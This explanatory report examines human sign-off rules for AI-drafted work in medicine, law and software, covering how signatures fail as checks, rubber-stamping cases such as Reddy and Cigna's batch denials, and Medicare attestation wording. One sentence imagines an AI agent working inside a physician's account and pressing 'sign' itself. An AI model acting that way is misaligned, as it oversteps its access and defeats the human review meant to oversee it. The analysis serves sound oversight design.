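# Co-signature and attestation rules for AI work that a human must approve

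## What a formal sign-off is and where one is already required

A sign-off is a named person's formal approval, without which a piece of work may not take effect. A prescription, a radiology report or a court filing, for example, has little force until someone signs it. That person is the signer, even if another person or an AI prepared the work. A co-signature is a second signature that a supervisor or peer adds to work someone else prepared. Some signers also give an attestation, a signed statement that they did a specific thing, such as "I reviewed the images".

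Institutions relied on sign-offs long before AI, mostly where mistakes have serious consequences and the person doing the work is junior or hurried. AI systems now draft much of the same paperwork, and regulators have mostly responded by keeping the human signature. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon et al., 2026), an article in *The BMJ*, notes that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review and approve AI outputs before anyone acts on them. According to the article, these recommendations rest on the fragile assumption that clinicians can care for patients and also reliably catch the errors of complex software. Nobody can test that assumption until it is clear what the signature means.

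### What a signature can do

A signature can identify the signer, certify that the signer reviewed the work, and commit the signer to answer for the result, but it often doesn't do all three.

According to the United Nations handbook *Promoting Confidence in Electronic Commerce*, a signature on paper identifies the signatory, gives certainty that this person took part in the signing, and associates the person with the content. The handbook does not list review among these functions. People may sign to associate themselves with a text that someone else wrote, and a witness who attests to a signing confirms only that the named person signed, not that the document is accurate.

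Programmers have separated these functions more clearly than lawyers have. Developers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, attach tags to each proposed change, or patch. Under the kernel documentation's *Submitting patches*, a contributor who adds "Signed-off-by" certifies that they wrote the code or otherwise have the right to submit it under an open-source licence. People who pass the patch along add the same tag, so that its route can be traced. Adding this tag does not certify that the code works. A reviewer who adds the separate "Reviewed-by" tag states that they carried out a technical review, passed any concerns to the submitter, and know of no remaining reason to reject the patch, but they expressly give no warranty that the code will work as intended. If the patch changes substantially afterwards, the author should remove the "Reviewed-by" tag. The same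 rule would also be sensible for any draft that a machine can regenerate in seconds.

A signer can also be held responsible for a record without being required to review it. The US regulation on electronic signatures in FDA-regulated industries, 21 CFR Part 11, requires organisations to hold individuals accountable for actions taken under their signatures, but that clause does not require the signer to read the record first.

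Medicare, the US public health insurer for older and some disabled people, does not specify which function a signature must serve. *Complying with Medicare Signature Requirements* (2024), from CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, defines a handwritten signature as a mark "signifying knowledge, approval, acceptance, or obligation". A physician's signature may therefore show only that they knew what a note contained, not that they approved it. CMS also lets the author of an unsigned record, other than an order, supply an attestation later, unless some other rule requires the signature before a particular event. A late attestation can settle who wrote the note, but it is much weaker evidence that anyone checked the note before others relied on it.

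Anyone writing a sign-off rule for AI has to name each function they want the signature to serve, because a rule that requires only "a physician's signature" may produce no more than a name.

### The older practices behind the evidence

Much of what researchers know about second signatures and second looks comes from practices that predate AI drafting.

In teaching hospitals, supervising physicians co-sign the notes of trainees and students. Medicare lets them verify a student's note with a signature and date, provided they were present and performed or repeated the examination and decision-making themselves. According to the American Medical Association's guide *Are physicians required to redocument nonphysician entries in the patient record?*, the share of student notes that attending physicians reviewed at Stanford Children's Health rose from 4% to 84% once the hospital adopted student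 documentation under the relaxed rules. The increase suggests that supervisors read a note when they can use it, but it doesn't show how many mistakes they found.

The evidence on double reading, in which two readers interpret the same image before a decision, comes from breast screening. Many European programmes read mammograms this way because a second reader can find cancers that the first missed. If the readers disagree, the case goes to arbitration, often by a third reader or a panel. The second reading is an independent check, which radiologists call blinded, if the second reader doesn't know the first reader's answer, and a primed check if they do.

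Nurses face the same choice in the many hospitals that ask two of them to check a high-risk medicine, such as insulin or chemotherapy, before one gives it. The check is independent if the second nurse works out the dose alone, and primed if the second nurse just nods when the first reads the dose aloud. The two signatures on the chart don't show which kind of check took place.

Part 11 differs in that it governs the electronic signature itself. The FDA issued it in March 1997 for the records that drug makers, device makers and other regulated firms must keep. *21 CFR Part 11* (Code of Federal Regulations, 2024) requires a signed electronic record to show the signer's printed name, the date and time of signing, and the meaning of the signature, "such as review, approval, responsibility, or authorship". These details must appear on any screen display or printout. Each signature belongs to one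 person, and the system must link it to its record so that nobody can cut and paste it elsewhere by ordinary means. The wording on meaning was still in force in June 2026 (eCFR, *Signature manifestations*).

In *Electronic Records; Electronic Signatures* (1997), the notice that accompanied the final rule, the FDA responded to a commenter who objected that these details would not prevent inaccurate entries. The agency said the details were meant to document who signed, when, and what the signature meant, not to prevent inaccurate entries. Another comment argued that supervisors should be free to replace a subordinate's signature with their own. The FDA called that falsification, but it did not object to a supervisor adding a signature to endorse the subordinate's work. It also declined to extend the accountability clause to companies, reasoning that individuals, not businesses, apply signatures.

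Two details of Part 11 matter for AI work. A person who signs many records in one continuous session must enter every credential, typically an identification code and a password, only for the first. Each later signature can require just one of them, which makes signing in bulk quick. The regulation also requires an activity log, the automatic record of who did what and when (hospitals call it an audit log), but only for actions that "create, modify, or delete" records, not for opening or reading them. A firm could therefore comply fully and hold a thousand records marked "review" with no trace of whether the signer opened any of them.

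### Where people now approve AI work

Medicare has directly addressed sign-off for visit notes, which AI "scribes" can draft by listening to the consultation. CMS revised its signature guidance in 2025 to cover artificial intelligence, according to its *MLN Connects Newsletter for September 4, 2025* (2025). *CMS Clarifies Medicare Signature Requirements* (2025), from LeadingAge, an association of aged-care providers, explains that a physician or other qualified practitioner must sign to authenticate a record transcribed by AI or dictation software, and that Medicare may deny claims that lack the signature. For human scribes, the Medicare contractor Noridian treats the signature as the physician's affirmation that the note adequately documents the care. The physician cannot honestly affirm this without reading the note.

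*California AB 3030* (2024) requires AI-generated messages to patients about their clinical information to carry a disclaimer and instructions for reaching a human, unless a licensed or certified provider has read and reviewed the message. The law doesn't quite require a sign-off, since an unreviewed message may still go out with the disclaimer and instructions. Carolyn Metnick, a health-care lawyer, mentions the concern that the exemption could give patients a false sense of security, and advises providers to make sure that clinician review does not become a rubber stamp.

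Radiology reports fit the definition more closely, because a draft by a trainee or an AI system ordinarily stays preliminary until a radiologist signs it. California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, allows only a physician or another competent health professional to deny care as medically unnecessary, even when the insurer uses AI to assess the request.

A sign-off can be designed to be temporary. In October 2026, Utah approved a pilot in which an AI system from Nolla Health issues first prescriptions for acne. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, describes three stages of oversight. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after the fact up to the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample. Only the first stage is a sign-off, because later prescriptions are issued without waiting for a physician's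 approval. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) lists two other new pilots in the state, for prescription refills and pelvic floor therapy plans.

Outside medicine, Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires a lawyer who files a paper in a US federal court to sign it. By signing, the lawyer certifies that they have made a reasonable inquiry. The rule makes no exception for text written by AI.

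Linux has the most explicit rule for code. According to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026), the rule arrived with version 7.0 of the kernel, after maintainers agreed that human accountability for patches was not negotiable. The Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* says that AI agents must not add "Signed-off-by" tags. The human submitter must review all the AI-generated code, check the licensing, add their own tag and take full responsibility. The rule as written covers all three functions, but the tag itself still certifies only the right to submit the code. The duty to review is in a policy document, and a maintainer cannot tell from the tag whether the submitter complied.

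### Rubber-stamping, and two ways it comes about

Rubber-stamping is signing without a review that could have changed the outcome. A radiologist who reads ten sound drafts and signs all ten has reviewed them, so agreement alone doesn't make a rubber stamp. An employee with no power to reject the work is rubber-stamping even after studying every page. Rules tend to be vague on this point. Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *LAAF*, reviewed 122 studies of accountability for applications built on language models and found that writers commonly invoke human oversight without stating who reviews, on what evidence, and with what authority to overrule.

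Under UK data protection law, a decision counts as solely automated if no human was meaningfully involved in it. The Information Commissioner's Office, the national regulator, explains in *Meaningful human involvement* that this involvement must be active, not just a token. The rules on automated decisions therefore still apply to an organisation whose reviewer only clicks "approve".

Formal authority may not be enough either. Toro-Tobon's article describes an endocrinologist who judges a thyroid nodule to be a harmless cyst while an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious. Accepting the flag could lead to needless and possibly harmful care. Overriding it means extra documentation, a justification for skipping the biopsy, and liability if the algorithm turns out to be right. The clinician may therefore accept the flag despite having better evidence against it. This is automation bias, the tendency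 to accept a machine's suggestion when other evidence shows it to be wrong. It is not clearly separate from rubber-stamping, but someone who examines the scan before deferring has done a review, even if a poor one.

Some signers never review the work. They do not open the file, or they sign faster than anyone can read. US courts have convicted signers for this, and the proof comes from activity logs, timestamps and the number of signatures in an hour. Other signers review properly at first, but after weeks of good drafts even a conscientious signer learns that there is rarely anything to find and reads less carefully. The log can look normal throughout, because the signer still opens each file and may keep it open for as long as before. To detect the decline, someone has to measure how many mistakes the signer catches, and measure again months later. One method is the planted error, a known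 mistake that an organisation inserts into the work under review to see whether the reviewer notices.

This also limits what short trials can establish. An experiment in which clinicians check AI drafts for an afternoon tests them when they are freshest. Utah's approval stage ends after 100 patients, which leaves little time for attention to fade but also reveals little about how a physician would perform at the ten-thousandth approval.

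### An invented radiology group

Suppose a radiology group gets 1,000 AI-drafted reports a day, and 2% of them, or 20, contain an important error. A full review takes two minutes and costs $5 per report, and it catches 70% of the errors. These figures are illustrative. The group is the deploying organisation, which means it puts the AI system to use and sets the signers' workload. The company that sells the system is the developer.

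Reviewing all 1,000 reports takes 2,000 minutes, or a little over 33 hours, so the group needs more than four people doing nothing else for eight hours. The review costs $5,000 a day. On average, the signers catch 14 of the 20 errors, at about $357 each, and miss 6. If they sign without reading, the group still ends the day with 1,000 signed reports and spends nothing on review, but all 20 errors get through.

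Now suppose that the signers skip half the reports and review the rest properly. They catch 7 errors, and the group spends $2,500. In a second group, the signers open every report and spend the full two minutes on it, but their attention has slipped and they catch only 35% of the errors. They also catch 7, and the group still spends $5,000. In both groups, 13 errors a day reach patients' records, and a test with planted errors spread evenly across the reports would give the same catch rate of about 35%. The activity log would show the difference, with 500 unopened reports in the first group and none in the second, but an inspector who had only the log would pass the second group.

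## Signatures without review in court and insurance records

In the invented radiology group, the activity log clearly showed which signers had skipped half the reports. US prosecutors accused a real radiologist, Rajashakher Reddy, of skipping more than nine in ten reports. A jury convicted Reddy in 2011, largely on computer records. Two years later an appeals court vacated every conviction and described the same records as patchy in its opinion.

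### The Reddy case

Reddy owned Reddy Solutions, an Atlanta company that read X-rays and other scans remotely for hospitals in the Southeast, most of which had no full-time radiologist. A company radiologist was supposed to look at the images, write a report, sign it and send it back. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Atlanta Radiologist Guilty of Fraudulently Passing Off Diagnoses Prepared by Non-Physician Employees* (2011), technicians known as radiology practice assistants instead looked at most of the images and wrote the reports. They were not qualified to interpret scans and cost a fraction of what a radiologist would. Reddy signed some of their reports himself and told staff to sign others in his name.

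The prosecution's main evidence was that Reddy signed 71,512 reports in the eight months from May 2007, while the logs of the image-viewing software recorded only 5,840 views by him, according to the Eleventh Circuit's appeal decision in *United States v. Reddy* (2013). These figures put the share viewed at about 8%.

Eight months is roughly 243 days, so Reddy's name went on about 290 reports a day, including weekends and holidays. The government's expert radiologist testified that nobody could physically have produced that much, but the arithmetic alone doesn't prove it. At two minutes a report, the time allowed in the invented group, 290 reports take a little under ten hours. That pace would be very hard to keep up for eight months, but many of the images were plain X-rays, which are quicker to read than CT scans.

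Dozens of reports went out under Reddy's signature while he was on aeroplanes without internet access. Prosecutors said employees had signed them with his password, at his direction. Staff also testified that they saw him sign reports so fast that he didn't seem to open the images. Witnesses said that when investigators subpoenaed the viewing logs, Reddy had employees destroy them and fabricate new ones that showed him viewing the images.

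The jury found Reddy guilty on 32 of 37 counts: 20 of wire fraud, seven of mail fraud, four of health care fraud and one of obstruction. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Atlanta Radiologist Sentenced to Prison* (2011) reports a sentence of four and a half years in prison, three years of supervised release, a $15,000 fine and $919,000 in restitution. Both press releases predate the appeal, so anyone citing them should also cite the 2013 decision.

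Reddy's defence was that he had done the work but the logs had not recorded it. They covered only images viewed through the company's main server in Atlanta, not those a radiologist viewed through a server at a client's hospital. Reddy said he had spent long periods at one such hospital, Upson, where another of the company's physicians had also worked. The logs showed 64 views for that physician's roughly 7,077 reports, or less than 1%, so by the prosecution's measure the colleague looked nine times worse than Reddy. The company's IT director, who testified for the prosecution, called the logs "junk". The government called a witness to dispute Reddy's account of how well the client-site servers worked.

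One of the assistants particularly remembered 4 July 2007, when the logs showed 26 views by Reddy and 253 signed reports. The assistant called the figure of 26 "ridiculous" because Reddy had spent the day giving him feedback on hundreds of reports and berating him for mistakes in his drafts.

There was also an innocent explanation for the fast signing. The company's transcriptionist typed up the reports Reddy dictated and returned them in large batches. A radiologist who had studied the images earlier in the day could reasonably sign one report after another, as fast as the computer allowed. However, the transcriptionist said Reddy dictated 150 or more reports a day, which could be as little as half of the daily average.

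Benjamin Sacks, a radiologist working for the defence, compared 1,060 of the company's reports with their images and agreed with 1,053 of them. The trial judge kept this review from the jury because of how Sacks had drawn the sample. The software provided random sets of 50 reports, but Sacks chose which ones to read from each set by "gut feeling", and only 336 of the 1,060 fell within the period covered by the charges. On appeal, the Eleventh Circuit held that the prosecution should have raised these objections in cross-examination. It therefore vacated all the convictions and ordered a retrial, although it described the government's circumstantial evidence as strong.

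In his review, Sacks agreed with Reddy's reports 99% of the time, but that can't settle whether a radiologist looked at the scans. The appeals judges thought the review highly probative, because assistants with so little training could hardly have been right so often unless a radiologist had checked their reports. But signing reports unread leaves them as accurate as the drafts. In the invented group, 98% of the drafts contain no important error, so a signer who read none of them would still be right 98% of the time. Sacks also had each report in front of him along with the image, which may have produced more agreement than a fresh reading would have. The high agreement is still good news for the patients, and the government offered no evidence that any had come to harm.

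The *November 2014 Public Board Actions List* (2014) from Georgia's Composite State Board of Medical Examiners includes a reinstatement order for a physician named "Rajashaker P. Reddy", presumably the same man. The list gives no reasons.

### The Radiology Group

The evidence against The Radiology Group, another Atlanta company that reads scans remotely, is firmer because the company admitted the main facts. In March 2024 it and its chief executive, Anand Lalaji, agreed to pay $3.1 million to settle a civil fraud suit. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Attorney Announces $3.1 Million False Claims Act Settlement With Radiology Company*, the allegation was that radiologists "rubber stamped" reports that contractors in India had prepared.

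The arrangement closely resembles AI drafting. Contractors not licensed to practise in the United States looked at the images first and wrote a draft. A US radiologist was then supposed to review the images independently, correct the draft and sign it. The admissions in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order of Settlement and Dismissal* (2024) centre on one signer, "Radiologist A", who approved over 100,000 reports between April 2013 and July 2019.

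That total averages about 43 reports a day over the whole period, which is an ordinary workload, but the speed of the approvals showed that Radiologist A was not reviewing some reports properly. A CT scan consists of fifty to more than a thousand images, and Radiologist A often approved CT reports in under 30 seconds. In December 2017, Radiologist A approved a report on a scan of the abdomen and pelvis in less than 16 seconds. At that speed, viewing even fifty images would have meant looking at about three a second, with no time left to read the draft. The company admitted that a proper review in that time was impossible.

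The company had begun tracking review times in 2017 and had found Radiologist A's "notably short". In October, two months before the 16-second approval, it asked for "more realistic" times.

Besides the timing, missing "critical" tags were a warning sign. Reports with urgent findings needed the tag, and the contractors in India couldn't add it, so the US radiologist had to. Hospitals and clinics repeatedly complained that Radiologist A had left it off. A signer can pass along a good draft without reading it, but a task that only the signer can do shows fairly quickly whether the signer is paying attention. Sign-offs for AI drafts could include such a task.

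Radiologist A may not have been the only one to sign reports without reviewing them. The Justice Department's *Complaint-in-Intervention of the United States* alleges that the company's internal reports showed certain radiologists signing over 10,000 reports in a month. That is at least 320 a day with no days off, more than Reddy's average. The company's admissions don't include this figure.

The company also admitted that it had frequently billed federal programmes as though Lalaji had read scans that other radiologists read. According to the complaint, Lalaji and the other owner did less than 10% of the work but were listed as the responsible physician on over 80% of the claims to Medicare's outpatient programme. An auditor who relied on those claims to check workloads would have checked the wrong people.

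### What a false attestation costs

In both radiology cases, prosecutors treated the signature as part of a false request for money, rather than basing the case on a missed tumour. Medicare's standard claim form has the physician certify that the services were "personally furnished by me". If a radiologist only clicked "approve" on someone else's reading, that statement is untrue even when the reading is correct. This theory does not depend on the drafter being human, so it should apply equally to a radiologist who bills for reading a scan that only an AI system has read.

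The False Claims Act, the main federal law against defrauding the government, allows the government to recover three times its losses plus a penalty for each false claim. The Act's definition of "knowingly" covers reckless disregard and deliberate ignorance as well as actual knowledge, and the government does not have to prove intent to defraud. An organisation therefore gains no protection by declining to check how fast its signers work. An organisation that checks, as The Radiology Group did, and then only issues a gentle reminder is probably in an even worse position.

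The penalty is often smaller than the maximum. The federal share of The Radiology Group's settlement was about $2.68 million, exactly half of it restitution, so the company paid double the restitution amount rather than triple. The settlement did not release the company from possible criminal charges. It also did not release Radiologist A, who paid nothing under it and who the government believed had left the country. The possible penalties in a criminal case are far greater. Each count against Reddy carried up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $250,000.

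Surgeons have faced the same law over attestations about where they were. In June 2024, Baylor St. Luke's Medical Center in Houston, Baylor College of Medicine and a surgeons' practice jointly agreed to pay $15 million over overlapping heart operations. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Texas medical center institutions agree to pay $15M record settlement* says the settlement resolved claims that they broke Medicare's rules on teaching physicians and on informed consent. In a teaching hospital, a senior surgeon may leave parts of an operation to trainees but must be present for the critical parts.

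According to Community Impact's *Baylor St. Luke's reach $15M settlement in heart surgery billing lawsuit* (2024), the government alleged that surgeons went into second or third operations without naming a backup. They also allegedly skipped the "time-out", when the surgical team pauses to go over the risks, and falsely attested that they had been physically present for the "entire" operation. The three institutions dispute the allegations and admitted no liability, and no court has ruled on the claims. The whistleblower received $3,075,000, about a fifth of the $15 million settlement.

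The alleged attestations were unusually easy to test. A surgeon can't be present for the whole of two overlapping operations, so the start and end times from two operating rooms are enough to contradict the claim. The statement "I reviewed the images" is much harder to disprove, because a radiologist can have a scan open while thinking about something else.

### Cigna's batch denials

PxDx, a system used by the health insurer Cigna, compares the procedure on a claim with the patient's diagnosis. If the diagnosis isn't on Cigna's list for that procedure, the system marks the claim for denial and a company doctor signs off. The news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported in March 2023 that Cigna's doctors had denied over 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

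Two months of denials therefore took 100 hours of physician time, or two and a half working weeks for one doctor. The average is so low because the doctors signed in batches without opening the patients' files. A former Cigna doctor told the reporters that 50 denials took about ten seconds.

Cigna defended PxDx as simple sorting software, not AI, that speeds up payment for common, inexpensive tests. The company also said that PxDx handles claims after treatment, so it doesn't stop anyone from getting care. These points may be true, but patients still get the bill for denied claims, and Cigna's defence doesn't answer the complaint that a doctor's name was on a medical judgment that no doctor had made.

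Patients sued Cigna in federal court in California. In March 2025 the judge dismissed some of their claims and allowed others to proceed, including the argument that Cigna can't hand decisions about medical necessity to an algorithm when the health plan leaves them to a medical director. At that stage a judge asks only whether the allegations, if true, would support a claim, so the ruling didn't establish how Cigna's doctors worked. It does suggest that if a contract names the person who must decide, a click from that person may not count as a decision.

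### Lawyers who signed invented citations

Courts have been quicker to punish lawyers, because a legal filing can itself prove that nobody checked it. Language models sometimes invent court decisions with plausible names and citations, and anyone who looks one up finds that it doesn't exist. A brief that relies on invented cases is close to conclusive evidence that the lawyer who signed it never made the reasonable inquiry that Rule 11 requires.

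The best-known example is *Mata v. Avianca*, decided in New York in 2023. Steven Schwartz, a lawyer, had used ChatGPT for the research. He wasn't admitted to practise in that court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the filing. LoDuca didn't check the citations. The judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 jointly. The ruling accepted that lawyers may use AI tools. LoDuca's fault was trusting a colleague's research completely, as many second signers do.

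Penalties have since become harsher. In *Johnson v. Dunn* (July 2025), a federal judge in Alabama concluded that fines were not deterring lawyers from filing invented citations. She publicly reprimanded three lawyers from a large firm and removed them from the case, although only one of them had used ChatGPT.

Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher, keeps a public database of court decisions that deal with AI-invented material. It passed 500 entries in late 2025. Many entries concern people who represented themselves, so the total overstates the number of lawyers involved.

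### The signs these cases share

High volume is the easiest sign of signing without review to spot, but probably the least reliable. One expert thought Reddy's 290 reports a day were impossible, while the defence considered them extraordinary but possible. Radiologist A's total was unremarkable when averaged over six years. Raw counts also don't account for difficulty. Reddy argued that if the court had weighted his reports by complexity, his workload would have been only slightly higher than that of the company's next busiest radiologist.

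Speed is better evidence, provided that the recorded time covers the whole review. Sixteen seconds for an abdominal CT is damning because the admissions rule out a proper review in that time. A few seconds between signatures may mean nothing if the signer read the scans that morning and signed the typed reports when they came back in the afternoon.

Batch approval has the same problem. Reddy's transcriptionist and Cigna's former doctor both described people signing long runs of documents in one go. The two accounts differ in whether anyone had examined the cases beforehand, which can't be determined from the signatures. The FDA's shortcut for signing many records in one session makes both practices equally convenient.

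A shared password is different because it always defeats the purpose of the signature. If employees sign with the boss's password, the record doesn't even identify the signer, and every other entry under that login becomes suspect. In Reddy's case, it took flight times to expose the practice. The AI equivalent would be an agent that works inside a physician's account and can press the "sign" button itself.

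Each of these signs has some innocent explanation except the last, so a case built on one of them is fragile. The Radiology Group's admissions are persuasive because several kinds of evidence agree: the approval times, the missing tags, the complaints from hospitals, and the company's own warning. Reddy's prosecutors leaned heavily on a single log, and the defence found the hole in it. (A later section deals with what to log and how to read it.)

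### How common is it?

These cases can't be used to answer that question, because they became public through routes that are more likely to expose some kinds of misconduct than others. They do show that people sign without review, sometimes on an enormous scale and for years.

Insiders are one of those routes. The Radiology Group's former director of operations and a radiologist who had worked for it on contract brought the original suit, and the Houston case also began with a whistleblower. The False Claims Act pays whistleblowers a share of what the government recovers. It applies only where government money is involved, so the colleague of someone who rubber-stamps software changes or private insurance denials has no comparable reason to come forward. This route is also slow. The Radiology Group's insiders sued in April 2019 over conduct that went back to 2013, and the settlement came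 almost five years later. If a wave of rubber-stamped AI drafts began in 2025, it might not lead to settlements until about 2030.

Prosecutors also need behaviour that a jury will find indefensible, such as a radiologist approving a CT report in 16 seconds, which is too little time to review it. Signers who open every scan but have stopped paying attention could be far more common and still hardly ever appear in court.

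Records of invented citations have a different bias. Opposing lawyers have a strong incentive to look up the cases in a brief, and judges' clerks check them too, so a fair share of these failures probably comes to light. Nobody is paid to recheck a radiology report in the same way. The difference between Charlotin's hundreds of entries and the handful of radiology cases therefore doesn't show that lawyers are more careless signers. The database also can't give a failure rate for lawyers, since nobody knows how many filings contained AI-written text that the signer had checked properly.

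The cases also do not show how much harm the missing reviews caused. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution noted that the settlement with The Radiology Group left open whether any patients had been misdiagnosed. To find out, radiologists would have to reread a sample of Radiologist A's scans without seeing the original reports.

From 2017, the company tracked how long its radiologists spent on each review. A billing chart from 2016 listed twelve of them. The review times would have shown what share of the firm's signers approved scans faster than anyone could read them, which would have been partial evidence of how common signing without review is. The admissions give times only for Radiologist A.

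## Writing the attestation: what the signer certifies

Over three decades, Medicare has changed how much a supervising doctor must write to be paid for a visit that a trainee largely carried out. It once required a personal note, and it now accepts a signature and a date for some drafts. Anyone writing an attestation for AI work also has to decide how much the signer must write.

### From a personal note to a signature and a date

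Medicare pays separately for the work of residents (doctors still in specialist training), so supervisors can bill only for something they did themselves. Under CMS's *Medicare Carriers Manual* (2002), supervisors had to document personally that they had performed the service or been physically present for its key parts, and that they had taken part in managing the patient. A resident's statement that the supervisor had been present wasn't enough.

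Supervisors could refer to a resident's note and add a sentence or two instead of repeating it. CMS was much stricter about students. A supervisor could rely on a student's record of the patient's past history, family history and general symptoms, but had to write out the history of the current illness, the examination and the decision-making again.

CMS also published sample wordings. It accepted a sentence beginning "I saw the patient with the resident and agree". It rejected "Seen and agree", "Patient seen and evaluated" and a countersignature alone, because an auditor couldn't tell from them whether the supervisor had been present, examined the patient or had any part in the plan.

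The University of Virginia's *Teaching Physician Documentation* (2024) instructs physicians to include an "I, me, or my" statement, so "Patient seen" is unacceptable but "Patient seen and examined by me" is fine. The pronoun doesn't prove that anyone saw the patient, but it turns a vague phrase into a claim by a particular person, which can be shown to be false, as in the court cases over false attestations.

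The most informative of CMS's samples include a clinical finding. In one, the supervisor agrees with the resident's note except that the heart murmur is louder, and orders an ultrasound. In another, the patient's legs are weaker than the resident recorded. A doctor who hadn't examined the patient could hardly write either sentence honestly, and a colleague could check both against the patient. But CMS never required such details.

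Some physicians bought a rubber stamp that read "Seen and Agreed" and used it under other people's notes. *Make Sure Doc Signs Note Instead Of Rubber-Stamping*, from AAPC, an association of medical coders, quotes a physician educator who had been on a conference call when someone asked CMS about the practice. CMS answered "No" but had not put this in writing. The article suggests a 70-word statement instead, in which the physician claims to have confirmed the key findings, reviewed the test results, worked on the plan with the resident and edited the note. This statement claims much more, but only the resident's name is specific to the case, so the rest could also be stamped under any patient's note.

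CMS relaxed the student rule in 2018 as part of a broader effort to reduce paperwork. Its *E/M Service Documentation Provided by Students (Manual Update)* (2018) allowed supervisors who had performed or repeated the examination and decision-making themselves to verify a student's entries instead of rewriting them. CMS's *Medical Review of Evaluation and Management (E/M) Documentation* (2018) then instructed the contractors who audit claims to consider the requirement met, from 14 August 2018, if the supervisor "signs and dates" the student's entry.

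Oddly, a bare countersignature on a resident's note was still unacceptable, while a signature and date were enough on a note by a student, who knows less. The defence is that a supervisor who has personally repeated the student's examination is adopting the note as an account of their own work, whereas a supervisor may have left much more of the visit to a resident. This holds only if the supervisor did repeat the examination, and the signature no longer shows that.

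The rule on residents' notes changed next. From January 2019, notes by a physician, resident or nurse could show that the teaching physician had been present, according to BC Advantage (2019), a publication for medical billers. This reversed the 2002 position. BC Advantage still recommended a full attestation because private insurers might not follow Medicare. A year later, CMS extended the option to "review and verify (sign/date)" notes to all physicians, physician assistants and advanced practice nurses, according to its *Summary of Policies in the Calendar Year (CY) 2020 Medicare Physician Fee* (2019). They could now sign notes by students, nurses and other members of the medical team without rewriting them. The regulation in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, still requires the record to document that the teaching physician was present.

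### What the relaxation saved, and what it gave up

The main argument for the changes is that rewriting a note you agree with adds nothing for the patient. It may not make the doctor think either, because clinicians can rewrite by copying. Michael Wang and colleagues at the University of California, San Francisco, traced the source of every character in 23,630 hospital progress notes by 460 clinicians, as HealthDay (2017) reported. In a typical note, clinicians had typed only 18% of the text, copied 46% and imported 36% from elsewhere in the record, according to MedCity News. The notes came from students, residents and hospital doctors treating patients directly, so the study doesn't show how supervisors rewrote student notes, but it makes it hard to assume that supervisors wrote them from scratch.

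The official figures don't show how much of the saving comes from the signature and date alone, because each covers a whole package of billing changes. CMS's *Trump Administration Strengthens Medicare by Reducing Provider Burden and Valuing Time Spent* projected that the 2020 rule would save clinicians 2.3 million hours a year. McDermott+'s *Top 10 Takeaways* (2018) reports a projected $87 million reduction in administrative costs from the previous year's rule.

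In return, CMS gave up the supervisor's own account of the examination, which an auditor could have checked for conflicts with the student's. The auditor now has only a signature and a date from the supervisor. CMS may have judged that the rewritten accounts were mostly copied text and of little use as evidence, which is defensible.

CMS's 2018 instruction to its auditors mentions only the signature and date, but the American Medical Association (AMA) advises physicians to do more. In the AMA article *Myth or fact?*, Robeznieks explains that a physician who verifies a student's entry attests that it is correct. Kevin Taylor, a physician at the AMA, adds that supervisors need a statement that they reviewed the documentation, performed the essential parts of the history and examination, and agree with the note subject to any changes.

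CMS's 2002 rules for medical images were stricter, and they are the closest parallel to AI-drafted radiology reports. Medicare wouldn't pay for a resident's reading that the supervisor had only countersigned. The supervisor had to indicate that they had personally reviewed both the image and the resident's interpretation. If the supervisor's signature was the only one on the report, Medicare assumed that the supervisor had done the whole reading.

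An AI system doesn't sign anything, so an AI-drafted report may carry only the radiologist's signature. If a lone signature is assumed to mean that the signer did the work, the radiologist would be claiming to have interpreted the scan personally. A radiologist who only checked the draft needs to write that down.

### Statements that the software supplies

Doctors can now insert a complete attestation into an electronic record with a short typed command, which has made the rubber stamp obsolete. At the University of Virginia, typing ".attemreview" produces a statement that the physician has "reviewed or discussed" the resident's history, examination and plans and concurs with them. The command is for cases in which the supervisor never saw the patient. Supervisors can use it truthfully whether they read every line or only had a brief conversation.

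Another of the university's recommended statements ends, "I concur with or have edited all elements of the provider's note." This is true whether the physician corrected half the note or changed nothing, so the wording protects the signer from making a false statement, but the reader learns very little from it.

The template for student notes at Trinity Health, a system with 92 hospitals, has the opposite problem. The template, which Robeznieks reproduces, has the physician declare that they "made appropriate changes" and modified the decision-making to reflect their own. If the student's note needed no changes, a careful supervisor has to delete part of the template or sign something slightly untrue.

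Some templates leave room for facts about the case. The University of Virginia offers a dozen statements to choose from, several with blanks. For example, a surgeon who attests to being present for the key parts of an operation has to write in which parts those were. Filling in that blank properly requires knowing something about the operation, although a surgeon could still paste in the same answer every time.

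At the New Jersey health system Virtua, a supervisor who clicks "Attest" on a student's note sees a default statement. Virtua's *Student Note* (2023) says that the legal department has approved the wording and that it "should not be altered". Little depends on this attestation, because student notes are outside the legal medical record and the supervisor has to write a separate note to bill. A hospital that applied the same instruction to AI drafts would prevent its signers from recording what they had done.

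University of Utah's *Notes* (2022) requires residents to click "Edit" before signing a medical student's note. The click opens the note for editing and may be recorded in the activity log, but it takes about a second and doesn't require the signer to read anything.

### What hospital records show about co-signing

*The Impact of Diagnosis-Specific Plan Templates on Admission Note Writing Time* (Rumlow, Almodallal and colleagues, October 2024) provides the nearest thing to a measurement of supervisors' review, although it was designed to test whether templates would save residents time at a 190-bed children's hospital. The study used activity logs covering 9,840 admission notes by 62 residents over two years. Before the templates arrived, the average note took about 87 minutes of everyone's combined time. The supervising physician spent 2.1 of those minutes editing and signing, compared with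 1.6 minutes for notes written with a template, a difference that wasn't statistically significant.

Two minutes may be enough, since the supervisor may already have examined the child and discussed the case on the ward. But the log counted idle time until the system logged the user off after 20 minutes, so some of the two minutes may have gone on a phone call. The researchers also excluded 4,369 notes with no recorded supervisor time from this part of the analysis. If supervisors signed any of those without opening them, the real average was lower.

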